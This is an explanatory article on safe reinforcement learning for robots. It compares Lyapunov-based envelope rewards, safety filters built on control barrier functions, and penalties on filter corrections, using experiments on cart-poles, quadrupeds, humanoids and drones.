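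Control engineers use a *Lyapunov function* V to measure, as a single number, how far the robot is from a desired state, such as upright and still. A stabilising controller makes V shrink at every step. States with V below some level form a region around the desired state. This region is a *safety envelope* if it lies inside the safety limits and a suitable policy can keep the robot there.

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute a reward from a safety envelope. They use "safety-embedded reward" for this type alone, so *envelope reward* is a clearer name. Their method, Phy-DRL, also adds a conventional controller's output to the network's actions, which makes the reward's own effect hard to judge.

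### Turning safety limits into an ellipsoid

The simpler of the two test robots is the cart-pole, a simulated cart that moves along a track to keep a pole upright. Its state s consists of the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω. The cart must stay within 0.9 metres of the centre, and the pole within 0.8 radians (46°) of vertical.

The design starts from a linear model, in which the next state after action a is As + Ba. Cao and colleagues derived the matrices A and B from the cart-pole's equations of motion by ignoring friction and assuming small angles. A linear controller sets a = Fs, so the model predicts a next state of

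$$\bar{A}s, \qquad \text{where } \bar{A} = A + BF$$

The distance from the desired state is $V(s) = s^\top P s$, a weighted sum of the squares and pairwise products of the four quantities in $s$. The states with $V \leq 1$ form an ellipsoid.

A solver finds F and P together, under two conditions. The ellipsoid must lie inside the safety limits, and in the model the controller must shrink V to less than a fraction α of its value at every step:

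$$s^\top \bar{A}^\top P \bar{A} s < \alpha\, s^\top P s \quad \text{for every } s \neq 0$$

The solver picks the solution whose ellipsoid has the largest volume. For the cart-pole, α is 0.98, so V falls by more than 2% per step.

When both velocities are zero, the published P gives

$$V = 4.61x^2 + 11.29\,\theta^2 + 11.61\,x\theta$$

With the cart 0.3 metres to the right of centre and the pole leaning 0.2 radians to the right, V is about 1.56, which is outside the ellipsoid. If the pole leans 0.2 radians to the left instead, V is about 0.17, well inside. Both states are equally far from the safety limits, but the cart has to drive toward the end of its track to catch a pole that leans right, and back toward the centre to catch one that leans left. The last term of the formula accounts for this difference, which separate penalties on position and angle would miss.

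The published ellipsoid extends to an angle of 0.813 radians, slightly past the limit of 0.8. Multiplying P by 1.04 would fix this error without changing the controller.

The larger uncertainty is whether any policy can keep the real robot inside the ellipsoid. Cao and colleagues note that there may be no such policy if the linear model is too inaccurate. In a simulation with friction and the full equations of motion, their linear controller lost control of the pole even after starting inside the ellipsoid. The neural network therefore has to make up for what the linear model leaves out.

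### The envelope reward

In Phy-DRL the robot's action is the sum of the network's output and the controller's:

$$a = a_{\text{net}} + Fs$$

The envelope reward compares the distance that the model predicts for the next state with the distance the robot actually reaches. If s⁺ is the actual next state, the reward is

$$r = s^\top \bar{A}^\top P \bar{A} s \;-\; s^{+\top} P s^{+}$$

The designer can add a term for performance. For the cart-pole this is $-a_{\text{net}}^2$, which discourages large corrections by the network.

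For the pole that leaned left, V was 0.170, and the model predicts that the controller alone will reduce it to 0.160 in one step. If friction leaves V at 0.165, the reward is −0.005. If the network's correction lowers V to 0.150, the reward is +0.010. When the model is exact and the network does nothing, the reward is zero.

The reward has no jump at the edge of the envelope, so a step that takes V from 0.99 to 1.01 incurs no special penalty. Neither the boundary value of 1 nor α appears in the formula, and the safety limits affect the reward only through P.

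If the designer halved both cart-pole limits, the solver would return the same controller and a P four times as large. Without the performance term, every reward would also be four times as large, so the best policy would not change. Tightening all the limits in proportion therefore does not make the robot more careful, although their relative sizes do affect what it learns. With the performance term, tighter limits have some effect because the reward weights distance more heavily relative to the penalty on the network's corrections.

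### From the reward to a guarantee

Cao and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in the ellipsoid never leaves it if r is at least α − 1 at every step. A short proof takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
V(s^+) &= s^\top \bar{A}^\top P \bar{A} s - r \\
&\le \alpha V(s) - r \\
&\le \alpha - (\alpha - 1) = 1
\end{aligned}$$

The first line rearranges the definition of the reward, without the performance term. The second uses the design condition on the controller. The third uses V(s) ≤ 1 and r ≥ α − 1. The next state is therefore also in the ellipsoid, and the same argument applies to the step after it.

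For the cart-pole, α − 1 is −0.02, so V may exceed the model's prediction by at most 0.02 in any step. A smaller α allows larger errors. An α of 0.8 would raise the margin to 0.2, but the controller would have to shrink V by more than 20% per step in the model, which leaves the solver fewer ellipsoids to choose from.

The robot could stay in the ellipsoid without ever settling, swinging back and forth forever. A stricter condition, r > (α − 1)V(s), rules this out. Substituting it into the second line of the proof gives V(s⁺) < V(s), so the robot gets closer to the desired state at every step.

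The condition r ≥ α − 1 is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so a policy that fails it may still be safe. If the left-leaning pole went from 0.17 to 0.20 in one step, r would be −0.04 and the condition would fail, although the robot would still be far from the edge.

Under the theorem, any policy that meets the condition is safe, even one trained on the task reward alone. Training on the envelope reward makes high values of r more likely, but it maximises a discounted sum, so the return can be high despite one very bad step.

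Checking the condition is difficult because it has to hold throughout the ellipsoid. With 20 grid points along each axis, the cart-pole's four-dimensional ellipsoid contains about 49,000 points to test, and that of a walking robot with a 12-dimensional state contains about 1.3 trillion. Even if the condition held at every grid point, it could still fail between them. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that these problems make the condition impractical to test for now. They report that it held in the cart-pole's final training episode, but one episode follows only one path through the ellipsoid.

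A safety filter based on a control barrier function imposes a similar inequality on each action before the robot carries it out. Phy-DRL does not enforce its inequality while the robot runs.

### The Lyapunov reward

Phy-DRL's main baseline uses a reward from Westenbroek, Castaneda and colleagues (2023), in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. They add a Lyapunov term to an ordinary task cost so that a robot can learn to stabilise itself from less data. In the notation above, the term is

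$$r_{\text{Lyap}} = s^\top P s - s^{+\top} P s^{+}$$

The Lyapunov reward is positive whenever the robot gets closer to the desired state, while the envelope reward is positive only when the robot gets closer than the model predicted. For example, a step from 0.170 to 0.165 earns +0.005 under the Lyapunov reward and −0.005 under the envelope reward.

The difference does not affect a policy optimized only one step ahead, because the two rewards differ only in their first terms. Those terms depend on the current state, which the current action cannot change. Any difference in the best policy must come from later steps.

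As in potential-based shaping, each later state appears in two consecutive rewards. Collecting the two terms for each state $s_k$ gives

$$G_{\text{env}} = s_0^\top \bar{A}^\top P \bar{A} s_0 - \sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^{k-1}\, s_k^\top \left(P - \gamma \bar{A}^\top P \bar{A}\right) s_k$$

$$G_{\text{Lyap}} = s_0^\top P s_0 - \sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^{k-1}\, (1-\gamma)\, s_k^\top P s_k$$

The first term of each sum depends only on where the robot starts. After that, both returns are penalties on future distance, with different weights. The table gives these weights as fractions of V for the two example states:

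| Discount factor γ | Lyapunov reward | Envelope reward, pole leaning left | Envelope reward, pole leaning right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

At γ = 0.99, the Lyapunov reward almost cancels out over an episode. Only 1% of each future distance remains in the return, so a modest penalty on motor effort could outweigh it. The envelope reward keeps 7 to 12 times as much for these two states. Westenbroek and colleagues' theory applies to small discount factors, where this cancellation is less of a problem.

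Cao and colleagues also used small discount factors, 0.4 for the cart-pole and 0.2 for a walking robot. At these values, the two rewards weight future distance almost equally in the example states. For the walking robot, the design condition guarantees a weight between 0.8 and 1 in every direction under the envelope reward, compared with 0.8 under the Lyapunov reward. The best policies under the two rewards should therefore be similar, so a large difference in safety would be surprising unless one reward is much easier to learn from.

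Cao and colleagues give a reason why it might be. The Lyapunov reward includes the progress the linear controller is already expected to make, so the critic has to learn to predict that progress as well as the model's errors. The envelope reward subtracts the expected progress, leaving only the model's errors and the network's corrections. This is plausible, but it concerns the speed and stability of learning more than the safety of the best policy.

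### Safe starting states on the cart-pole

For the main cart-pole comparison, Cao and colleagues trained Phy-DRL on the envelope reward and trained a network without the linear controller on the Lyapunov reward. Both used DDPG, the same network sizes and 75,000 training steps, and episodes ended when the robot broke a safety limit. Both rewards discourage falls, and neither policy was trained on a task reward alone.

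They then started each robot from many states and marked the states from which it never left the ellipsoid. They separately marked those from which it left the ellipsoid or started outside it but stayed within the safety limits. Phy-DRL stayed in the ellipsoid from every tested start inside it. The safe regions were much smaller for the network trained on the Lyapunov reward and for the linear controller alone. They published the results as two-dimensional plots of these regions, without numbers. The plots cannot cover every combination of the four state variables.

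Phy-DRL kept the whole tested area safe after 50,000 training steps, while the baseline still did not after 200,000. Cao and colleagues also gave the baseline the linear model to predict future states, but this did not help. Access to the model therefore does not by itself explain Phy-DRL's advantage.

The added controller might explain the difference. Phy-DRL starts training with a controller that pushes the cart in roughly the right direction, so the network only has to correct it, while the baseline has to learn to balance from scratch.

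The performance term also treats the two robots differently. As published, it penalises the square of the network's action, which excludes the controller's push in Phy-DRL but is the entire push in the baseline. For the pole that leans left, the linear controller applies a force of about 5.5 in the model's units. Phy-DRL loses nothing for this, while the baseline would lose about 31 for the same push, although V is only 0.17. A baseline trained on that formula would have a strong incentive to let the pole fall. The network's raw output lies between −1 and 1, so if the penalty applies before scaling, the effect would be much weaker, though the two robots still faced different trade-offs between effort and balance.

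*Physical Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Safety Guarantee* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, is more informative about the controller. It trained a cart-pole with tighter limits of 0.6 metres and 0.4 radians. Training converged much faster with the envelope reward and the added controller than with the Lyapunov reward alone. Adding the controller to the Lyapunov reward sped up training similarly, and the training curves reached similar levels after about 40,000 steps.

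This suggests that the controller caused most of the speed-up. The experiment does not include a run that uses the envelope reward without the controller. Such a run would show how much the reward can do alone, and it is possible because the reward formula needs only the matrix Ā, not the controller itself.

### A walking robot on snow and wet roads

The second Phy-DRL experiment used a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. Its body height had to stay within 0.13 metres of 0.24 metres, and its heading within 0.17 radians (10°) of straight ahead. Its forward speed had to stay between zero and twice the commanded speed.

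Cao and colleagues tested four policies on two slippery surfaces, with two speed commands on each. Negative speeds mean walking backwards.

| Policy | Training steps | Snow, 1 m/s | Snow, 0.5 m/s | Wet road, −1.4 m/s | Wet road, −0.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phy-DRL | 1 million | Within limits | Within envelope | Within limits | Within envelope |
| Network with Lyapunov reward | 10 million | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |
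| Linear controller alone | None | Left envelope | Left envelope | Left envelope | Within envelope |
| Standard walking controller | None | Left envelope | Left envelope | Left envelope | Within envelope |

The standard controller corrects position and velocity errors in proportion to their size. The robot can leave the envelope without breaking a safety limit, because the envelope covers only part of the permitted region.

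Phy-DRL was the only policy to stay in the envelope on snow at 0.5 metres per second, so the learned correction clearly improved on the linear controller alone. But on the wet road at −0.4 metres per second, the linear controller stayed in the envelope on its own, so Phy-DRL could have succeeded there without a good reward.

Cao and colleagues plotted the robots' paths but did not report how often each policy failed over repeated runs, so these results are less precise than violation rates. They published one P for the robot, and its ellipsoid extends to speed errors of 0.97 metres per second. The limits for the two slower commands are only 0.5 and 0.4. Unless they recomputed P for each command, the robot could have stayed inside the envelope in those two tests and still exceeded the limits.

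Phy-DRL and the learned baseline also differed in several ways:

- They had different rewards.
- Only Phy-DRL had the linear controller added to its actions.
- Phy-DRL's critic had 4,636 parameters and used products of state variables as inputs to its layers, with some connections removed to match the known form of the reward. The baseline had an ordinary critic with 35,585 parameters.
- The baseline trained for ten times as long.

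The longer training should have helped the baseline, so it does not explain the violations. The network could partly explain them. In a separate comparison of critics, Cao and colleagues found that two of their three specialised critics, all but the smallest (2,391 parameters), gave higher episode rewards and steadier training than the ordinary one.

### Changing only the reward

In an appendix to the Phy-DRL paper, Cao and colleagues compare the two rewards directly, which the main experiments do not. They trained the walking robot twice with the full Phy-DRL system, once with the envelope reward and once with the Lyapunov reward. Both runs used the same controller, networks and training length, and neither reward included a performance term. An episode lasted up to 10,200 steps but ended early if the robot fell, defined as its body height dropping to 0.12 metres or lower.

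They reported how many episodes fit into a million training steps. Falls shorten episodes, so a lower count means the robot fell less often or walked longer before falling.

| Critic | Episodes with envelope reward | Episodes with Lyapunov reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,636 parameters | 351 | 376 | 7% fewer |
| 8,081 parameters | 348 | 409 | 15% fewer |

The envelope reward did better with both critics, but each number is an average over only three random seeds, and the published table does not include the variation between seeds. Chance could therefore account for differences of this size, particularly in the first row.

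Even in the best case, at least 250 of the 348 episodes ended in a fall, because at most 98 full-length episodes fit into a million steps. Combining the envelope reward with the controller did not make training safe, which would matter if the robot learned on hardware.

The discounted sums predict a modest difference at γ = 0.2. The envelope reward may make learning somewhat easier, but the experiment does not test whether the finished policies differ in safety. It also does not test higher discount factors, where the two rewards diverge more.

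In the main comparison, the Phy-DRL robot stayed within the limits in all four conditions and the baseline robot in none. When only the reward changed, the number of training episodes differed by 7% to 15%, which supports a much smaller claim about the reward. Most of Phy-DRL's advantage over the baseline probably comes from the controller and the network, or from how they work together with the reward.

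### A Lyapunov reward against a hand-designed one

Unlike the Phy-DRL experiments, *CLF-RL* (Li, Olkin and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary hand-designed reward as the baseline, on the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. CLF stands for control Lyapunov function, a Lyapunov function that suitable actions can always decrease.

A walking robot has no single desired state, because its legs have to keep moving. Li and colleagues therefore generate a reference motion for each commanded speed and measure the robot's error relative to it. The error, η, covers 21 quantities, including the position of the centre of mass, the swinging foot and the arm joints, together with their velocities. The Lyapunov function is V = η⊤Pη.

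One term of the reward depends on the size of the error, and another on how fast it shrinks:

$$r_v = 10\,\exp(-V/\sigma), \qquad r_{\dot v} = 2\tanh\!\big(-(\dot V + \lambda V)\big)$$

Here $\dot V$ is the rate of change of V, σ sets the scale of the error and λ is the desired rate of decay. The reward also includes smaller terms for keeping the standing foot in place and avoiding abrupt or forceful movements. The formula for $r_{\dot v}$ is one of two versions that Li and colleagues describe.

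Suppose λ is 1 per second and V is 1. The decay term is about +1.5 if V is falling at 2 per second and about −2 if V is rising at the same rate. A reward for tracking alone has the same value in both cases at that moment, although one robot is recovering and the other is getting worse.

The decay term is closely related to the envelope reward. If Δt is the length of a step, the expression inside the tanh is

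$$\frac{(1 - \lambda\Delta t)\,V(s) - V(s^+)}{\Delta t}$$

Both rewards compare the next distance with a target. In Phy-DRL the target is the linear model's prediction, and in the other reward it is the current distance reduced by a fixed percentage. The Lyapunov reward used as a baseline for Phy-DRL has a weaker target, the current distance.

Li and colleagues trained three policies with PPO. Two used the Lyapunov terms, one with reference motions from a simple pendulum model of walking and the other with reference motions from an optimisation of the full robot's movement. The third used a hand-designed reward for following speed commands. This reward also encouraged the robot to stay upright and avoid slipping, and included a survival bonus, so it was safety-embedded in the broader sense. All three policies were trained with the same terrain, robot models and random variations.

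The researchers simulated 50 random configurations, with the torso's centre of mass shifted by up to 5 centimetres horizontally and 1 centimetre vertically. The robot's speed varied less under both Lyapunov policies than under the baseline. Both policies also followed speed commands more accurately than the baseline with an extra 8 kilograms on the torso.

Li and colleagues loaded the real robot with a backpack that added 1.765 or 3.55 kilograms. The Lyapunov policy trained on the optimised motions walked almost exactly as before. The baseline's tracking got much worse, and with the heavier load it drifted off the course and hit a table. The Lyapunov policy also completed a quarter-mile outdoor walk over concrete, tiles and gentle slopes without a failure, but the baseline was not tested on this walk.

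The collision with the table is a safety violation in the ordinary sense, but it is a single event. The experiments mainly measure how well the robot follows a commanded speed, and Li and colleagues do not report fall or collision rates. Better tracking under a heavy load probably makes accidents less likely, but how much less likely is unknown.

It is also unclear how much the Lyapunov terms contributed. The two Lyapunov policies learned from reference motions that already contained a workable gait, while the baseline had to discover one from speed commands and penalties. A policy trained with an ordinary tracking reward and the same reference motions might have gained much of the same robustness.

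Li and colleagues tested part of this by removing the decay term and keeping the reward for a small tracking error. During steady walking, the policy trained with both terms averaged closer to the commanded speed, but the two policies responded similarly to changes in speed. This modest benefit appeared in simulation without the extra mass, so the decay term may not explain the results with the backpack.

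### Learning the Lyapunov function

Phy-DRL and CLF-RL rely on a designer to supply V, through a linear model or a set of reference motions. Other methods learn a Lyapunov function alongside the policy. Gill and Constantinescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, note that existing versions need a lot of data because they learn only from the current policy's experience. Their method can also use data from earlier policies. They build the learned function into SAC and PPO and test the method on a simulated pendulum and a quadrotor.

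A learned V avoids the errors of a linear model but introduces its own. The three-line proof requires the decrease condition to hold in every state. A solver can ensure this for a linear model, but a network fitted to data has been checked only in states the robot has visited, and few of those may be near the edge of the safe region.

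## Rewards that penalise a safety filter's corrections

A *safety filter* replaces any unsafe action the policy proposes with a nearby safe one. The size of the correction measures how unsafe the proposed action was, so a designer can subtract it from the reward. The policy then loses reward for proposing an unsafe action, even though the robot never gets into danger.

The filter also prevents accidents directly, so the penalty's effect is hard to judge. A robot may rarely crash with its filter on even if it has learned nothing about safety.

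### A control barrier function for braking

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, h, which is zero or positive in the states the robot may occupy and negative elsewhere. For the corridor robot at distance d from the wall, with speed v and maximum braking a, a suitable choice is

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

This is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. If it is negative, the robot is doomed. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

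$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of h, and α sets how abruptly the robot may approach the limit. Far from the wall h may fall quickly, but at h = 0 it may not fall at all. For h to be a valid barrier function, the robot must always have an available action that satisfies this condition. Full braking satisfies it here because it keeps h constant.

If u is the acceleration, the condition becomes

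$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

Suppose the robot is 1.2 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, with a at 2 metres per second squared and α at 5 per second. Then h is 0.2 metres, and the acceleration u may be at most −1 metre per second squared. If the policy proposes to speed up at 1 metre per second squared, the filter makes the robot brake at 1 instead, a correction of 2. A proposal to brake at 1.5 passes unchanged. At the same speed but 2 metres from the wall, the limit is +3, so the proposal to speed up would pass.

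A barrier function only has to stay above zero, rather than shrink toward a target as a Lyapunov function does, so the robot can do any task inside the safe region. A *model predictive safety filter* also keeps the robot safe, by simulating its next steps and checking that it could still reach a state known to be safe. Both methods look further ahead than the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, which restricted only the next step.

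### Why a policy behind a filter can stay unsafe

In the braking example, the filter turns every proposal above −1 into the same action. Speeding up hard and coasting therefore lead to the same next state and the same reward, so a perfect critic gives them the same value. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The reward doesn't discourage the policy from proposing full acceleration, and the policy will drive into the wall if an engineer removes the filter. Similarly, the robot in the study by Guerrier and colleagues drove straight through its obstacle.

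A correction penalty makes these proposals unequal:

$$r^{\text{safe}} = r - w\,\lVert u - u_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2$$

When w is 0.1, the reward falls by 0.4 for a proposed action of +1, by 0.1 for 0 and by 0.004 for −0.8. The critic also learns to predict later corrections, so the policy can learn to slow down before the filter has to act.

If the filter is perfect and stays on, any penalty weight above zero is enough in theory to ensure that the best policy never needs correcting. A policy that triggers corrections produces the same motion and task reward as one that proposes the corrected actions itself, but only the first incurs penalties. The penalty therefore doesn't change the best motion. A fixed penalty for accidents, by contrast, has to exceed whatever the robot could gain from one.

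Random exploration weakens this result. PPO draws training actions at random around a mean. If the mean is at the filter's limit and the draws have a standard deviation of σ, the filter corrects half of them on average, and the expected penalty is wσ²/2 per step. A large w therefore pushes the mean away from the limit, even when the best safe action is at the limit.

Markgraf and colleagues tested the penalty with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a simpler relative of PPO, using four weights from 0.1 to 2. With the best weight for each task, returns improved substantially on a pendulum and a quadrotor and slightly on a building's energy system, but fell slightly on a navigation task where the shortest route runs close to the obstacles. Larger weights could reduce returns sharply on the pendulum.

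### Three changes to quadrotor training

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested every combination of three changes to training: filtering the actions, penalising the squared size of each correction, and using the filter to start episodes only from states it could keep safe. They used PPO and a model predictive filter on a simulated Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, which had to fly a figure of eight in 5 seconds. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone could not follow it exactly without violating them.

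Filtering removed nearly all training violations, especially with safe starts. The correction penalty also reduced violations and made the flight smoother, though its effect depended on its weight. Policies trained with filtering and safe starts reached 80% of their final return in a tenth as many steps as ordinary PPO, and passed a return of 200 in 40% as many. But training with all three changes took about five times as long per step. At that speed, the policies would reach 80% of their final return in about half the computing time of ordinary PPO, but would take about twice as long to pass a return of 200. The saving in steps would matter more on a real drone.

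Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then tested all three changes together, at several correction weights, against ordinary training with a fixed penalty for each violation. The highest possible return was 250, and the returns below exclude all penalties.

| Training | Penalty weight | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
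| Ordinary | 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Ordinary | 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% |
| All three changes | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| All three changes | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| All three changes | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| All three changes | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

A policy can come to depend heavily on its filter, as the third column shows. At a weight of 1, the drone had the best return in the table with the filter on and almost failed without it. At a weight of 10, the average return was the same either way, but returns varied much more between tests with the filter off. Larger weights led to fewer violations, but none of the policies was safe without the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise keeping the filter even when the reward penalises corrections.

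The last column barely changes as the penalty weight rises a thousandfold. The drop in training violations from 82.8% to 0.22% therefore came from the filter and the safe starts, not the size of the penalty. The few remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution. With the filter on during testing, the best correction weight gave a return only 2% higher than the best fixed penalty.

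The policies for a real Crazyflie were trained in a noisier simulation, where the filter's model was less accurate. There, the share of training steps with violations did fall as the correction weight rose, from 11.9% at a weight of 0.1 to 6.3% at 1 and 2.7% at 10. This suggests that the penalty helps more when the filter is imperfect, but the standard deviations were about as large as the averages. In five real flights per policy, all with the filter on, a correction weight of 1 gave a return of 316, compared with 312 for a fixed violation penalty and 264 for no penalty. The fixed penalty, which needed no filter during training, therefore achieved most of the gain over no penalty.

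### CBF-RL: the reward, the filter and both

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, aimed for a policy that could run without a filter. During training, their method filters every action and adds a barrier term to the reward. For a robot whose action is a velocity v, the filter first computes

$$c = \nabla h^{\top} v + \alpha h$$

where ∇h is the direction in which h rises fastest. If c is negative, the proposed velocity breaks the barrier condition by that amount, and the filter adds the smallest velocity that brings c back to zero:

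$$v_{\text{safe}} = v - \frac{c}{\lVert \nabla h \rVert^2}\,\nabla h$$

This needs no numerical solver, which matters when thousands of simulated robots train in parallel. Yang and colleagues also prove that a condition written for continuous time carries over to a simulator's short steps, with an error that shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter.

The reward term for their navigation task is

$$r_{\text{cbf}} = 100\left[\min(c,\,0) + \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert v - v_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}{0.5^2}\right) - 1\right]$$

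The first part penalises the shortfall in the barrier condition. The second penalises the correction but never falls below −1. The 2025 version of the paper prints max instead of min, but min matches the term's stated purpose. Using max would reward the robot for moving away from obstacles and leave shortfalls unpenalised.

In this task, a disc-shaped robot crosses a square area to a goal, past randomly placed obstacles. The barrier term dominates the reward. If the robot proposes an action that breaks the barrier condition by 0.5, it loses about 113 in a single step. It can earn at most 20 per step from progress, and it loses only 1 for hitting an obstacle.

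The ablation trained PPO with the reward term, with the filter, with both and with neither. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test layouts in which the robot reached the goal without a collision:

| Training | Filter on at test | Filter off at test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward term and filter | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Reward term only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

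A robot trained with a safety filter but no penalty for the filter's corrections performed worse, once the filter was removed, than one trained with no safety measure. Adding the penalty raised the success rate without the filter from 38.7% to 92.7%. The two runs differed only in the reward, so the penalty very probably caused the improvement. A robot trained with the penalty alone scored 0.8 points lower than one trained with both the penalty and the filter, a gap that chance could explain.

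Policies trained with the filter also learned faster and avoided collisions during training. The filter may make the finished policy more robust too. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion and used no run-time filter, the combined method had a success rate of 91.7%, compared with 87.6% for the reward term alone. Yang and colleagues do not report how much results varied between repeated training runs, so this gap is less certain than it might seem from the number of test layouts.

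The results are weaker evidence that a correction penalty works better than other penalties. The "neither" baseline did penalise collisions, but by only a twentieth of the reward for one step at full speed toward the goal. No run used a larger collision penalty or an ordinary distance penalty. The table also supports keeping the filter where possible, since leaving it on reduced failures from 7.3% to 1.0%.

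### The humanoid without a filter

Yang and colleagues also used CBF-RL to train the Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran the policies on the real robot without a filter. For obstacle avoidance, they treated the robot as a disc moving across the floor. A depth camera located the obstacles, which the software approximated as cylinders. The robot steered around them even when its velocity command pointed straight at one.

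For stair climbing, h was the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the front of the next step. The robot could not see the stairs and had to judge them from its own joints and balance. It climbed a wooden staircase with 14-centimetre steps and several concrete staircases outdoors. On 30-centimetre steps, the CBF-RL policy succeeded, while a policy trained without CBF-RL caught its foot and stumbled.

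These tests show that the learned behaviour can transfer to hardware, but they give less evidence of its reliability because Yang and colleagues report no success rates over repeated trials. The stair policies also differed in more than the barrier term and the filter. The CBF-RL reward adjusted the target foot height to the step ahead and penalised force on the swinging foot, and either change could help a robot clear a high step.

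### Corrections based on information the policy lacks

A filter in a simulator can use the exact position of every object, while the policy may have only a camera. *PAC-MAN* (Yang, Li and Ames, 2026) studied this difference by teaching the simulated G1 to dodge balls. The basic reward encouraged the robot to keep the ball away from its pelvis and otherwise stay still. A second version added a barrier term covering every part of the body. A third also penalised the filter's corrections and, separately, letting the ball come too close.

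The table shows the percentage of throws that the robot dodged without falling. It walked back to its starting point between throws.

| Information available to the policy | Basic reward | Barrier term | Correction penalty, filter off | Correction penalty, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ball position | 96 | 93 | 95 | 98 |
| Fixed camera | 86 | 89 | 76 | 90 |
| Ball-tracking camera | 92 | 94 | 90 | 95 |

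With the fixed camera, the version with the correction penalty did ten points worse than the basic reward. Yang and colleagues suspect that the policy could not locate the ball accurately enough to learn what the filter was correcting. Two throws can produce nearly the same image but require different corrections, so part of the penalty cannot be predicted from the image. The better result with a ball-tracking camera supports this explanation. However, this third version added two penalties at once, so the correction penalty may not account for the whole drop.

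Neither safety reward beat the basic one, even with the exact ball position. Only the active filter did, and in every row it used the exact position, which a real robot would not have. For the hardware test, the researchers chose the policy trained with the barrier term and a fixed camera, and it dodged 19 of 20 balls thrown by hand.

### The case for leaving safety out of the reward

If the filter stays on, the policy may not need a safety term in its reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfect filter, which blocks every action that could take the robot out of the viability kernel and changes no other action. The filtered robot can then do everything a safe policy could do and nothing more, so maximising the task reward with the filter on gives the highest return a safe policy can achieve.

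Experiments tested the penalty for filter corrections using SAC on a simulated car in two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and circling inside a walled area. One filter simulated the result of each proposed action and checked that the car could still stop safely. With this filter, the car had no safety violations during training in any of the five runs per task, and its final return matched or exceeded that of SAC without a filter. A filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some violations, but fewer than unfiltered training.

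A filtered policy can also learn to avoid some corrections without being penalised for them, because needless corrections slow the task down. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robot policies that are trained and deployed with the same filter and learn to "cooperate with the filter" in this way. A correction penalty is therefore most useful when the designer plans to remove the filter, or when action aliasing slows learning.

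Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) go further in *FAITH*, arguing that safety penalties are a poor design. A penalty combines safety and progress in one objective, so both change the same network. If the corridor robot's goal lies beyond the wall, the task reward favours speed while the penalty favours braking, so an update that improves progress can undo gains in safety, and vice versa.

FAITH trains separate networks instead. A safety critic predicts the peak harm, the worst violation that will follow an action even if the robot then acts as safely as it can. A filter network learns to change each proposed action as little as possible while keeping the predicted harm within the limit. The task policy trains with PPO while the filter corrects its actions, and its reward has no term for the harm the filter is meant to prevent.

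### FAITH against penalties

The simplest test is another braking problem. A point moves along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but its reward is highest 2 units out. The penalty baseline subtracts β times the distance past the limit from the reward. When the point started where it could stay within the limit, FAITH had no violations in 4,096 test episodes per run, and it earned the highest return of the methods that stayed safe. PPO with a penalty either broke the limit or earned a lower return, depending on β. On a simulated car that had to circle inside a boundary, FAITH again had no violations, while every baseline had some.

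These results support the argument against penalties that begin only after a violation. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test earlier penalties, which worked much better for Hao's robot arm, or penalties on corrections. Each comparison also had only three training runs.

FAITH does not remove the need to choose a weight either. Its filter network minimises

$$\lVert a_{\text{safe}} - a \rVert^2 + \lambda \max\big(0,\; Q_h(s, a_{\text{safe}}) + \delta\big)$$

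where a is the proposal, $Q_h$ is the predicted peak harm and δ is a safety margin. In the braking problem, reducing the largest λ to a quarter of its usual value cut the share of safe episodes from 100% to 0.01%. Doubling it kept every episode safe and barely lowered the return. The weight appears easier to set than a reward penalty because it trades safety against the size of the correction, not against the task.

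On the circling task, the policy also achieved a higher return when its training took the filter's effect into account, averaging 19.2 compared with 9.0 otherwise.

The largest test used the G1 humanoid, which had to keep all 31 of its modelled body parts out of a zone representing a person. The robot followed a walking velocity command in both tasks, and in one it was also pushed at the start. Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with an ordinary walking policy, which they tested both alone and with a barrier filter that treats the robot as a point whose velocity can change instantly.

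| Controller | Safe episodes, walking | Return, walking | Safe episodes, pushed | Return, pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Barrier filter, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116 |
| Barrier filter, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

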